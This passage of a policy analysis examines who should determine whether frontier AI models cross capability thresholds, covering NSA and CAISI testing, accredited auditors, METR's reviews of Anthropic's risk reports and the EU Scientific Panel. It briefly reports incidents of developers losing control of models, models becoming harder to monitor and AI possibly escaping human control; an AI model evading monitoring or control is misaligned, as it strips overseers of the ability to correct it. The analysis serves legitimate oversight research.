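The Federation's proposal would add a check on the NSA without moving the decision. The Defense Department would appoint independent assessors from among the federally funded research and development centers, which are private or university-run institutions that work mainly for the government. The candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and centers run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. Their government agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess.

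Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do under FedRAMP. If an assessor thought the NSA had tested a model badly, the NSA could overrule the assessor, but people with security clearances could at least read a record of the disagreement. However, the centers would be less independent of the NSA than of the developers, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, already pays them.

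The Federation concedes that another assessor would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centers already have defense contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. Time looks like the harder constraint. If the whole review has to fit into 30 days, the agencies would have less time to test the model unless they tested it at the same time as the assessor.

The order gives no criteria for selecting the trusted partners. Under the proposal, NIST would also publish the qualifications for partners after consulting the NSA and CISA. That would make it harder for officials to give early access to favored companies, without revealing anything about the test.

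### Could a civilian body do it?

Before the order, the testing was mostly civilian. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its predecessor had worked under agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. By then, according to Tillipman, CAISI had reported more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models. It also published evaluations of Chinese open models, which the new framework leaves out.

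Spy agencies and the Commerce Department already disagreed about who should do this work, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies implemented the order. In his letter, Budd asked the White House to let CAISI continue its work and publish where possible. CAISI continued testing, and according to VandeHei, the companies told both CAISI and the NSA about their progress on encryption.

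A civilian office can get access to unreleased models and test them, as CAISI has done. But CAISI's experience doesn't show that such an office could impose an unwelcome ruling, because it had no legal threshold to apply and the companies had volunteered. According to the Congressional Research Service, the original agreements also didn't provide for public transparency or include every leading developer.

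Tillipman proposes that CAISI publish the standards and that the NSA supply classified threat information in a confidential annex. Qualified outside assessors would do some of the testing. Developers, Congress and the courts could then understand what a designation meant. She acknowledges that CAISI lacks the resources and legal backing for this.

*The Frontier Scenario*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes a more ambitious design. It tells the story of an invented company, Unicorn AI, under a regulator that the group would like Congress to create. Unicorn itself determines, from its computing power and spending, that the law covers it. It writes a safety framework with its own capability thresholds, and the regulator checks the framework against minimum standards before approving and publishing it. Ten to twelve federal examiners then work inside the company permanently. Before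 Unicorn uses a new model internally, evaluators from a national laboratory get 30 days to test a version without safeguards.

In the story, the evaluators get more hacking ability out of the model than Unicorn's own staff did. Unicorn had placed the model just below the threshold, but the evaluators' result puts it above. The company receives a findings letter, has seven days to respond, and can't use the model internally until it has dealt with the findings. So the company proposes the threshold, the regulator approves it, and the government's test result prevails in a dispute. This would fix two weaknesses of self-assessment, its vague commitments and its lack of a rule for resolving disagreements between a company and a public tester. The dispute over Unicorn's model stays confidential, but the threshold is in a published document, so the company knew the limit in advance.

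Unicorn also gives in with little resistance, which a real company might not do with a valuable model waiting. The system would need many staff too. Unicorn is the twelfth company in it, and twelve teams of that size would need 120 to 144 resident examiners, plus the laboratory's evaluators. By comparison, the EU unit that evaluates advanced models has fewer than 40 people. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that testing expertise has increasingly moved into private companies and that there is no settled science of assessing these models. To compete for testing experts, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes that the Commerce Department have a new federally funded center that could recruit more freely than an ordinary government office.

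A regulator with these powers would need a new law. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight of advanced models in a civilian-led federal system. Its co-sponsor Lori Trahan, in a statement quoted by Nolan, said this would keep AI governance where it "can be seen and questioned". The administration has so far preferred voluntary arrangements, including a September 2026 accord under which large developers agreed to hire outside auditors.

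## Could accredited outside auditors decide?

Six large AI companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. Perhaps those auditors could also decide whether a model has crossed a capability trigger. Governments already let private inspectors make similar decisions. In the EU, for example, a manufacturer can't sell a high-risk medical device until a private certifier has approved it.

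People use the word "audit" for roles with very different powers. Suppose a developer's framework requires extra safeguards once a model solves half of a set of hacking tasks, and the developer reports a score of 40%. An outside adviser might warn that the company gave the model too few tokens, but the company could ignore the warning. An auditor hired to verify the score would rerun the tasks under the same conditions, get 40% again and confirm the claim, even if those conditions were badly chosen. Only an auditor who can make binding rulings could require a larger token budget and, if the model then solved 60% of the tasks, impose the safeguards even if the company objected.

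Almost all the outside work on AI models so far has been advice or verification.

### What a certificate would need behind it

Before an auditor's ruling could bind anyone, a law would have to specify who accredits auditors as competent and independent. It would also have to specify who picks the auditor for a particular model, who pays, what the auditor may see, what a certificate confirms, and what legal consequences follow from issuing or refusing one.

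Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in California in 2025. In its 2025 form, the bill would have let the state's attorney general license private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, to certify AI models and applications. The attorney general could also have revoked a license. Certification would have been voluntary, but it would have helped developers defend themselves in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The legislature did not pass the bill that year.

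This model gives companies a reason to volunteer, but it also lets developers choose their certifier. If one organization were known to be lenient, developers would be tempted to choose it, and the attorney general would have to notice and revoke its license.

SB 813 would also have needed changes before anyone could use it for capability triggers, because its certificates would have concerned whether a developer was managing risk properly, not whether a model was powerful enough to need special treatment. And while a developer will pay for a certificate that protects it in court, it has no reason to pay for a finding that it owes extra duties unless the law requires it to.

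### The January 2026 proposal

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage of the nonprofit AVERI and a large group of co-authors, is the most detailed plan for outside audits. It proposes that private auditors, both commercial and nonprofit, check leading developers' claims about safety and security, and compare the developers' practices with their own policies, the law and industry best practice. The auditors would look at misuse, unintended model behavior, information security, and wider social harms such as addiction.

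The auditors would examine the whole company and not just one model, because a developer may use a dangerous model internally without releasing it. They would need to see model internals, training processes, and records of governance and of how the company allocates its computing power. They would also need to interview staff. To protect secrets, a few members of the team might read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises under a strict nondisclosure agreement.

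Because audits vary in depth, Brundage's group proposes four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, that tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor does | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system | The best of current practice; the suggested baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's word and assesses the company more broadly | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
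| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted and verifies more claims directly | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

These levels matter for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold because, in the worst case, the developer hides what the model can do. The group itself says that nobody can yet carry out an audit that would rule this out. An AAL-2 audit could still catch honest mistakes and careless testing, which are probably more common than fraud, but a law that treated the audit's result as final would rely partly on the developer's honesty.

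The proposal is less useful on thresholds. The group defines frontier AI by the moving one-year window described earlier, but it considers the choice of audit trigger secondary and thinks its main ideas would hold under other definitions. It also doesn't ask auditors to decide whether a model has crossed a legal threshold. Auditors would need standards to audit against, and the group expects auditing to complement regulation rather than replace it.

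One part of the plan would nevertheless bring auditors close to deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, because they could define their own metrics and criteria instead of just validating the tests a company had picked. In the hacking example, an auditor could reject the small token budget. The company could correct factual errors in the report but not influence its conclusions. Auditors would also state the assumptions behind their findings, and a finding would lapse automatically when its assumptions failed, so a report on one version of a model would not cover a much stronger version trained later.

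The group would make auditors disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop for a friendly auditor. An accreditation program would issue certificates at several tiers, with endorsements for specialties. To oversee the program, the group proposes an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The government would approve the new body's standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

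Several of the co-authors work for organizations that test AI models or certify products, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, and these organizations might get work from a growing audit industry. That is a reason to be careful with the group's optimism about how fast auditing can grow, but less of a reason to doubt what the group admits is impossible today, since that admission doesn't help to sell audits.

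### What Brussels and Washington are building

The EU has started working on accreditation. At a workshop on July 15, 2026, the AI Office showed experts from 19 organizations a draft system for scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Participants liked the idea but raised concerns, and asked how the scores for financial and managerial independence would work. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, says evaluators should know the risk they are testing for, have the skills to test for it and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The AI Office describes its position as provisional.

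Scoring evaluators is a weaker control than licensing them, but a bad score from the AI Office might still discourage developers from hiring an evaluator, because they want the office to believe the results. However, these evaluators are meant to help developers assess risks under Article 55 of the AI Act, which applies only to models already in the systemic-risk category, so they will mostly test models whose legal status nobody disputes.

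The American arrangement has deadlines but little else so far. President Trump and the six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

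The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a roadmap for technical controls by December 31. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by January 31, 2027, and to aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

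The deadlines are in an odd order, since a company can hire its auditor a month before it has the minimum standards to audit against. This may make sense if the auditor helps to write the standards, but it would then be checking rules it had helped to draft. The standards also concern conduct more than capability. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An auditor could confirm that a company had such controls without judging whether its model was capable enough to be a covered frontier model.

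| Arrangement | Who approves the auditor | Who hires the auditor | Effect of the auditor's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | An accreditation program, with an overseer whose standards the government approves | The company, on standard terms, until someone finds a better way to pay | Informs buyers, insurers and regulators; governments could require audits in contracts |
| SB 813 (2025 version) | California's attorney general | The developer | Helps the developer in some lawsuits |
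| EU external evaluators | The AI Office may score them | The developer | Evidence on the developer's handling of risk |
| White House accord | No approval process announced | The company | None in law |

None of these would let an auditor overrule a developer on whether a model has met a capability trigger, and in each of them the developer hires the auditor, at least for now.

### What METR could establish about Anthropic

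The best available evidence of what outsiders can find out comes from METR, which reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026. One of these, published in August, covered February to July. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it ran to 186 pages and raised the company's rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

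Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment on October 20 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe really was low as of July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training would have prevented it. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

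That last finding is a good argument for outside review, because nobody reading the public report could have made it. But the reviewers worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether the company's argument was coherent, but they couldn't establish for themselves what the models could do. Their agreement rested mostly on the models' limited abilities, which were the part of the argument they were least able to check.

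Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR made only small changes after the company commented, none of which altered METR's conclusions. This is to Anthropic's credit, but a public authority could hardly base a designation on evidence that the affected company had the right to suppress.

In an earlier review, METR (2026) showed how useful plain checking can be. Anthropic argued in its February report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, based partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's size, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the company's conclusion if it had seen only the report, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the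 model.

In November, METR had much more access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. This is about as close as an outside auditor has come to publicly contradicting a developer's determination.

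Such a review is also far from a ruling. A scientist facing mixed evidence can sensibly answer "plausible", but a law has to treat the model as either over the threshold or not. More access didn't settle the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which accompanied the review, explains that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about how to put it together. This is the report that Anthropic declined to give the British committee in full. The redactions removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR was allowed to list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss.

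An auditor can therefore know more than the public and still be unable to show the public why its conclusion is right. Letting the regulator, and perhaps a court, read the full report behind a determination could reduce this problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly proposes giving full reports to boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises the more basic concern that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Financial auditors can check a company's accounts because accountants have agreed what accounts should contain. AI companies don't usually make structured, standardized claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control.

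Cotra is writing about loss of control, where the evidence is especially thin. A hacking threshold would be easier to audit, since the auditor could watch a model break into a test network. An operation count would be easier still. Her point still suggests that lawmakers should be wary of accrediting people as experts in a measurement nobody knows how to make.

### Friends, fees and false readings

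Conflicts of interest are another problem. When Anthropic promised in September 2026 to let in embedded evaluators, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, named METR as an example. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that it is not, because METR had too few staff and Anthropic could revoke whatever authority it gave. METR itself had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties, such as having lived with or dated someone at the audited company, would generally have to withdraw from the audit.

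A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to get employee-like access. The company is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It set its own conditions for independence, one of which is that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. That rule is useful, but it wouldn't address the friendships and shared offices that Gyges complained about.

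METR's published work gives some support to both sides. In its May, October and November reviews it agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low or very low, which a suspicious reader might take as a sign of friendliness. But it also criticized the company's reasoning more harshly than a captured auditor probably would have. The field is small, and most people who can test advanced models have worked with people at the companies that build them, so a strict ban on such ties might leave almost no qualified auditors.

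An auditor's financial ties to the company it audits are easier to remove than personal ones, and there is unusually good evidence that financial ties matter. The Indian state of Gujarat requires some industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the ordinary system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013).

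The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system for two years. They assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, so an auditor could no longer win or lose a client because of its findings. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at some of these plants, and in the second year auditors also earned more if their readings proved accurate. The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

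The old system turned out to be largely corrupt. Its auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit, whatever the plant actually emitted. They reported that about 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, when the true share was about 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit. The plants they audited then reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a clean report.

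This is stronger than most evidence people cite about auditors, because random assignment means the difference came from the new rules and not from the kind of plant or auditor involved. We can't tell which rule had the largest effect, since the researchers introduced several together. A government that copied only the central payment might get a much smaller effect.

Some of the design would carry over well to AI. Developers could pay into a fund, and a public body could choose the auditor and pay it a fixed fee. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on their clients, and this arrangement is the obvious place to start. Random assignment would be harder because Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditors, while AI has a handful of leading developers and not many more organizations able to test their models.

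Repeat checks would be even harder. An engineer can measure the same chimney again and compare the result with the auditor's. But a second team testing the same model might get a different score because it wrote better prompts, and it would be unfair to dock the first team's pay for that. Repeat checks could still catch an auditor who misreported a score or skipped a test, but they would be less useful against one who favored the client in every judgment call.

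### Boeing's reviewers and PIP's certifier

Two well-known failures of delegated checking come up often in arguments like this one, and they are easy to misuse.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let some employees of aircraft manufacturers do certification work on its behalf. Boeing's 737 MAX went through this system. The plane had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Two of the planes crashed after MCAS did this, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

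During development, Boeing made MCAS more powerful and extended it to low-speed flight. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about that change. As a result, the training materials left out MCAS. A 2020 House committee investigation also found that some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA had known about problems and not passed them on, and that 39% of respondents to a company survey had felt undue pressure.

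Boeing's reviewers were employees, not outside auditors, so the case is a warning about officially authorized self-assessment. It is relevant to embedded evaluators only to the extent that they come to feel like employees. It also doesn't show that delegation usually fails, because the FAA relied on it through decades in which flying became very safe. The change to MCAS is the part most applicable to AI. The officials were working from an outdated description of the system, as an auditor would be if they approved one checkpoint of a model and the developer kept training it.

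Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French breast implant manufacturer, filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel it had declared. Under EU law it needed a certificate from a "notified body", a private organization that a member state has approved, and it chose TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company. TÜV Rheinland certified PIP's quality system, which allowed PIP to sell the implants throughout the EU. About 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants before French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

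TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced each visit in advance and did not test the implants or check the company's purchasing records. When a German patient sued, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that the law had not generally required certifiers to make surprise visits or examine the products. They had to take all necessary steps only once they had evidence that a device might not comply. The EU has since made unannounced visits compulsory.

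The PIP case is the closer parallel to accredited AI auditing, since the manufacturer chose and paid a private body whose certificate had direct legal effect. TÜV Rheinland was accredited and, as far as anyone has shown, did not know about the fraud. It failed because it examined what the company chose to show it, at times the company knew in advance. An AI developer could deceive an auditor with the same limits by supplying a weaker version of a model or leaving out the tests that went badly, and accreditation alone would not prevent that. Surprise checks and the right to search the company's test records might prevent it.

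Still, PIP committed a deliberate crime, and no one has shown an AI company doing anything like that to an evaluator. The facts were also simpler in PIP's case, since inspectors could establish that the silicone was the wrong kind once they looked at the right materials. An AI auditor with every record might still face the trouble METR had in November, when people who had seen the same evidence could not be sure which side of the threshold the models were on.

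## Could an independent expert panel decide?

An auditor hired by the developer has a reason to keep its client happy, and a government official may know too little about AI to overrule a company's scientists. A panel of independent experts might avoid both problems. The EU's Scientific Panel is the closest existing example, though it only warns the European Commission, which then decides what to do.

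### How the Scientific Panel works

Article 68 of the AI Act created the panel. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), its tasks include alerting the AI Office to risks, advising on which models have systemic risk and helping develop tests. National authorities can also ask for its help.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (European Commission, 2025) allows the panel up to 60 members, and the Commission chose the maximum in its call for applicants (European Commission, 2025). The Commission selects the members, who serve in a personal capacity for renewable two-year terms. At least four-fifths must come from EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, and each of these countries gets one to three members if a suitable candidate applies.

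During their term, members can't work for a company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with such a company that could affect their independence. They must publicly declare anything that might look like a conflict of interest, including relevant facts about close family. The regulation doesn't expressly ban members from owning shares in an AI company or require former employees to wait before joining. The Commission has to judge those cases from the declarations.

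The panel's main power is the qualified alert. The steps below come from the regulation and the text of the law in the European Commission's *Article 90*.

| Step | Who acts | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the alert | Panel members, on their own initiative if they wish | Reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for systemic risk |
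| Request company documents, if needed | The rapporteur, the member who leads the task | Backing from a third of the panel (20 of 60); the AI Office can refuse |
| Vote | The whole panel | A simple majority of members (31 of 60) |
| Send the alert | The panel | The facts, the reasons and a contact at the developer |
| Respond | The AI Office | Start measures or close the alert within two weeks of receiving it complete |

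The experts only need "reason to suspect" a problem and don't have to show that a model has crossed a threshold. An alert doesn't add any duties for the developer by itself, but it allows the Commission to demand documents, test the model or require the developer to reduce a risk, and it can lead to a designation. Under the law, the Commission "may" do these things but doesn't have to. If the AI Office wants more information from the panel, the two-week period starts only when it receives it.

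If the AI Office does act, three panel members advise the Commission on the measures. If it doesn't, it closes the alert, and the regulation doesn't require it to explain why. A majority of the panel could therefore warn that a model was dangerous and never learn why the AI Office disagreed. This omission is odd, because the AI Office must give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for documents.

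An alert could still help the AI Office test a dangerous model below the compute threshold, which is otherwise difficult. Article 90 allows an alert about a model that seems to belong in the systemic-risk category, and it lets the Commission use its powers to assess the matter. The AI Office could argue that it can therefore test first and classify afterwards. A developer could reply that Article 92's limits on testing such models still apply, and no court has settled the point.

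### What the members can see

The panel has no right of its own to examine a model. Its members can read published results, test public versions as other customers do, and hold hearings with companies and other interested groups. To see a company's internal records, they have to go through the AI Office.

A request for documents needs the support of 20 members, and the rapporteur must also show that the task would be impossible without the documents and that the request covers no more than the task needs. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide, taking trade secrets into account, and the company needs time to answer. If the documents are provided, only the rapporteur and up to two contributors may read them, for a limited time.

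This makes the vote harder to justify. Suppose the documents show that a developer tested a model's hacking ability with a very small token budget. The three members who had read the documents could judge whether the budget was too small, but the other 57 would have to vote without having read them. Some secrecy is necessary because 60 people across dozens of institutions can't easily keep a secret. But a large panel is valuable largely because its many specialists can check one another's reasoning, and they can't do that properly when only three have seen the evidence.

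The rules are also awkward for members who start an alert themselves. Only a rapporteur can request documents, and the Commission decides whether to appoint one. The regulation doesn't specify who would make the request if members began the work unprompted. It also provides payment only for tasks the AI Office has requested. Alerts about dangers the AI Office had overlooked might be the most useful, but members would apparently have to prepare them unpaid and perhaps without internal documents.

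Individual members can get more direct access to a model if the Commission appoints them to evaluate it. They then work for the Commission, which must excuse them from panel tasks they could no longer do impartially.

### Who sits on it

Before the Commission chose the panel's members, Zenner (2025), in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, criticized the national quotas. Zenner, who advises a member of the European Parliament, wrote that member states had pressed the Commission to include the quotas. He doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus would each have an expert on the most advanced models. He wanted the Commission to use the rule's exceptions and pick people who had tested such models themselves, including some in their 20s and 30s.

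The European Commission's final list includes at least one national of each of the 27 member states. Counting Iceland and Norway, 49 members are nationals of countries that the four-fifths rule favors, one more than the minimum. But the quotas are based on nationality rather than place of work, so an expert from a small country may have spent years at a leading foreign laboratory. The list also includes several people of the kind Zenner wanted. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Hjalmar Wijk has worked at METR. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, is also a member.

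Experts with no connection to industry are hard to find. Miles Brundage, who led the group behind *Frontier AI Auditing*, and Jacob Hilton both used to work at OpenAI. Evaluation groups like METR and Apollo also need developers' permission to test unreleased models, so a panel member from one of them might worry that voting for an alert would end their colleagues' access. The independence rule covers members' own jobs and contracts but doesn't address their employers' agreements with AI companies.

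Zenner didn't think such ties were a problem if enough members had none and the group as a whole was impartial. That seems about right for this panel. Most members work in universities, and since an alert needs 31 votes, a few members with industry ties couldn't issue or block one by themselves. In a smaller group that made binding decisions, one member with a conflict of interest would matter much more.

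The panel is less independent of the Commission than of industry. The Commission appoints the members and, on the panel's recommendation, the chair and vice-chair. Commission staff provide the secretariat, which has to agree to the panel's rules of procedure. One listed member, Alessandro Abate, is also the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser. These arrangements are normal for an advisory body, but they would be a weakness if the panel had to say publicly that the Commission had missed a dangerous model.

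### The panel's record

The duties on general-purpose models were due to begin in August 2025, a year before the Commission's powers to enforce them. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that officials planned to rely on the expert panel's alerts in the meantime. They believed the AI Office could respond to an alert by assessing a model's capabilities and risks, even with few formal powers. They also saw the arrangement as a way to encourage companies to sign the voluntary Code of Practice.

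The plan didn't work because the panel didn't exist for ten of the twelve months, so nobody could issue an alert. Applications closed on September 14, 2025, but the European Commission didn't announce the members until June 1, 2026. There was still no panel in April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and independent advice on hacking ability would have been especially useful.

The panel became more active in the autumn. On October 9, it held a special meeting with Commissioner Virkkunen to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models, whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and AI systems that improve themselves. Members then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic for information about recent incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

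The Commission also asked the companies about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The panel had discussed that subject at the special meeting, so its advice may have influenced the requests. The panel can usefully help officials ask better questions without an alert. This help also seems to have been quick, because the AI Office wanted to send the requests anyway.

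The second regular meeting, on November 23, was the first in person. Members were still discussing the scope of their initial work on evaluations, hacking, manipulation, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.

The panel does not appear to have issued a qualified alert by early December 2026. Neither the Commission's account of the November meeting nor its page about the panel mentions one, though the regulation doesn't expressly require anyone to publish an alert. The lack of an alert is only weak evidence that the panel is timid, because one might have added little. The leading models are already in the systemic-risk category, and the AI Office was already investigating the incidents. The panel will face a harder test when a model below the compute threshold starts to look dangerous.

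The panel could at least provide more people, since it has more members than the AI Office's evaluation unit has staff. But the members have other jobs, and someone still has to collect the evidence they need. Uuk describes an open letter in which several civil society groups complained that the EU's strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations. The groups want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results. Without that ability, the panel would often have to base its opinion on a company's unchecked figures.

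### When regulators ignore the vote

For decades, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has asked advisory committees of outside doctors and scientists to vote on questions such as whether a new drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The agency doesn't have to follow their votes. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) compared votes from 2010 to 2021 with the FDA's later actions, which matched 262 of 298 votes, or 88%.

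The FDA disagreed with the committees far more often when they opposed a new drug than when they supported one. It approved the drug in 20 of the 60 cases where a committee was opposed, and in 142 of the 147 where a committee was in favor. An earlier study by Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), which covered 2008 to 2015, found disagreement in 22% of cases, with the FDA usually stricter than the committee. The results may differ because the studies had different ways of counting drugs that the FDA first rejected and later approved on new evidence.

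On either count, the FDA follows its experts most of the time. That doesn't prove the experts influence its decisions, since the agency and the committee may reach the same conclusion from the same trial results. FDA committees also receive much better evidence than the Scientific Panel does. Before they vote, they get detailed briefings from the company and the agency's staff, based on trials the company had to run to get approval.

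The FDA usually chooses when to ask for advice, and it has been asking less often. Daval and colleagues counted 50 meetings of drug committees in 2012 and 18 in 2021. A regulator that doesn't want to overrule its experts can avoid doing so by not consulting them. The Scientific Panel has an advantage over the FDA's committees because it can issue an alert without being asked.

The FDA's best-known disagreement with a committee concerned aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. In November 2020, the agency asked the committee whether one successful trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked, given that a second trial had failed. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. The FDA approved the drug the following June, using a faster procedure that it had not asked the committee to consider. Three members resigned in protest, and Congress investigated.

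The experts lost, but the agency had to defend its decision because the vote was public. If the AI Office closed an alert in private, it might never have to defend that decision. The EU could fix this fairly easily by requiring the AI Office to publish its reasons for rejecting an alert, with trade secrets removed.

### Why expert committees can be slow

At the World Health Organization (WHO), an emergency committee of outside experts likewise advises on whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern", and the director-general decides. Like a capability determination, this decision requires a yes-or-no answer based on uncertain evidence.

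Critics have repeatedly said that this system acts too late. WHO learned of the Ebola outbreak in West Africa in March 2014, but the director-general didn't convene a committee until August. The committee recommended declaring an emergency, and she declared one on August 8, after more than 900 people had died. A review panel commissioned by WHO found the delay unjustifiable. The committee could hardly be blamed for it, since nobody had asked for its advice before August.

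In later outbreaks, some of the delay came from the experts. During the Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the committee advised against a declaration three times between October 2018 and June 2019, then advised in favor of one in July. In June, its acting chair had argued that a declaration would gain little and might do harm, because other countries could restrict trade and travel. That was a reasonable worry, but the members' task was to judge whether the outbreak met the definition. Experts who rule on AI models could make the same mistake by deciding that a model is below a threshold because they think the duties that come with crossing it are too heavy.

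The committee on COVID-19 first met on January 22 and 23, 2020, and its members disagreed about whether to recommend declaring an emergency. They met again a week later and recommended it, and the director-general declared the emergency the same day. An independent review in 2021 concluded that WHO could have declared it at the first meeting. A week is quick for most regulators, but it was a long time when the virus was spreading so fast.

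The director-general can also act sooner than the experts advise. In July 2022, he declared mpox an emergency although the committee's members opposed this by nine to six. If their advice had been binding, he could not have done so that day. Letting a public official overrule a panel may therefore make the system safer or weaker, depending on which of them is more cautious.

### Giving experts a binding role

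California's vetoed SB 1047 would have given more power over AI to an expert board, the nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would have appointed five members: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in AI safety, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The leaders of the legislature would have appointed the other four.

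Every year, a state agency would have updated the compute thresholds that determined which models the law covered. It would also have set requirements for auditors and issued guidance on preventing catastrophic harm. The board would have had to approve all of this before it took effect. By contrast, the Commission can change the EU's compute threshold without the Scientific Panel's consent.

But the board would have approved only the rules, and each developer would still have worked out whether its own model was above the threshold. That is a sensible use of part-time experts, because an annual review of a threshold leaves time for debate and requires no access to unreleased models. The board wouldn't have settled a dispute about whether a particular model was good enough at hacking to need extra safeguards.

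The UK's Competition and Markets Authority is a better example of using a panel to make binding decisions about individual companies. In April 2023, it blocked Microsoft's $69 billion purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard. A small inquiry group made the decision, drawn from a panel of independent experts, many of them part-time. Microsoft had to restructure the deal before the authority accepted it that October.

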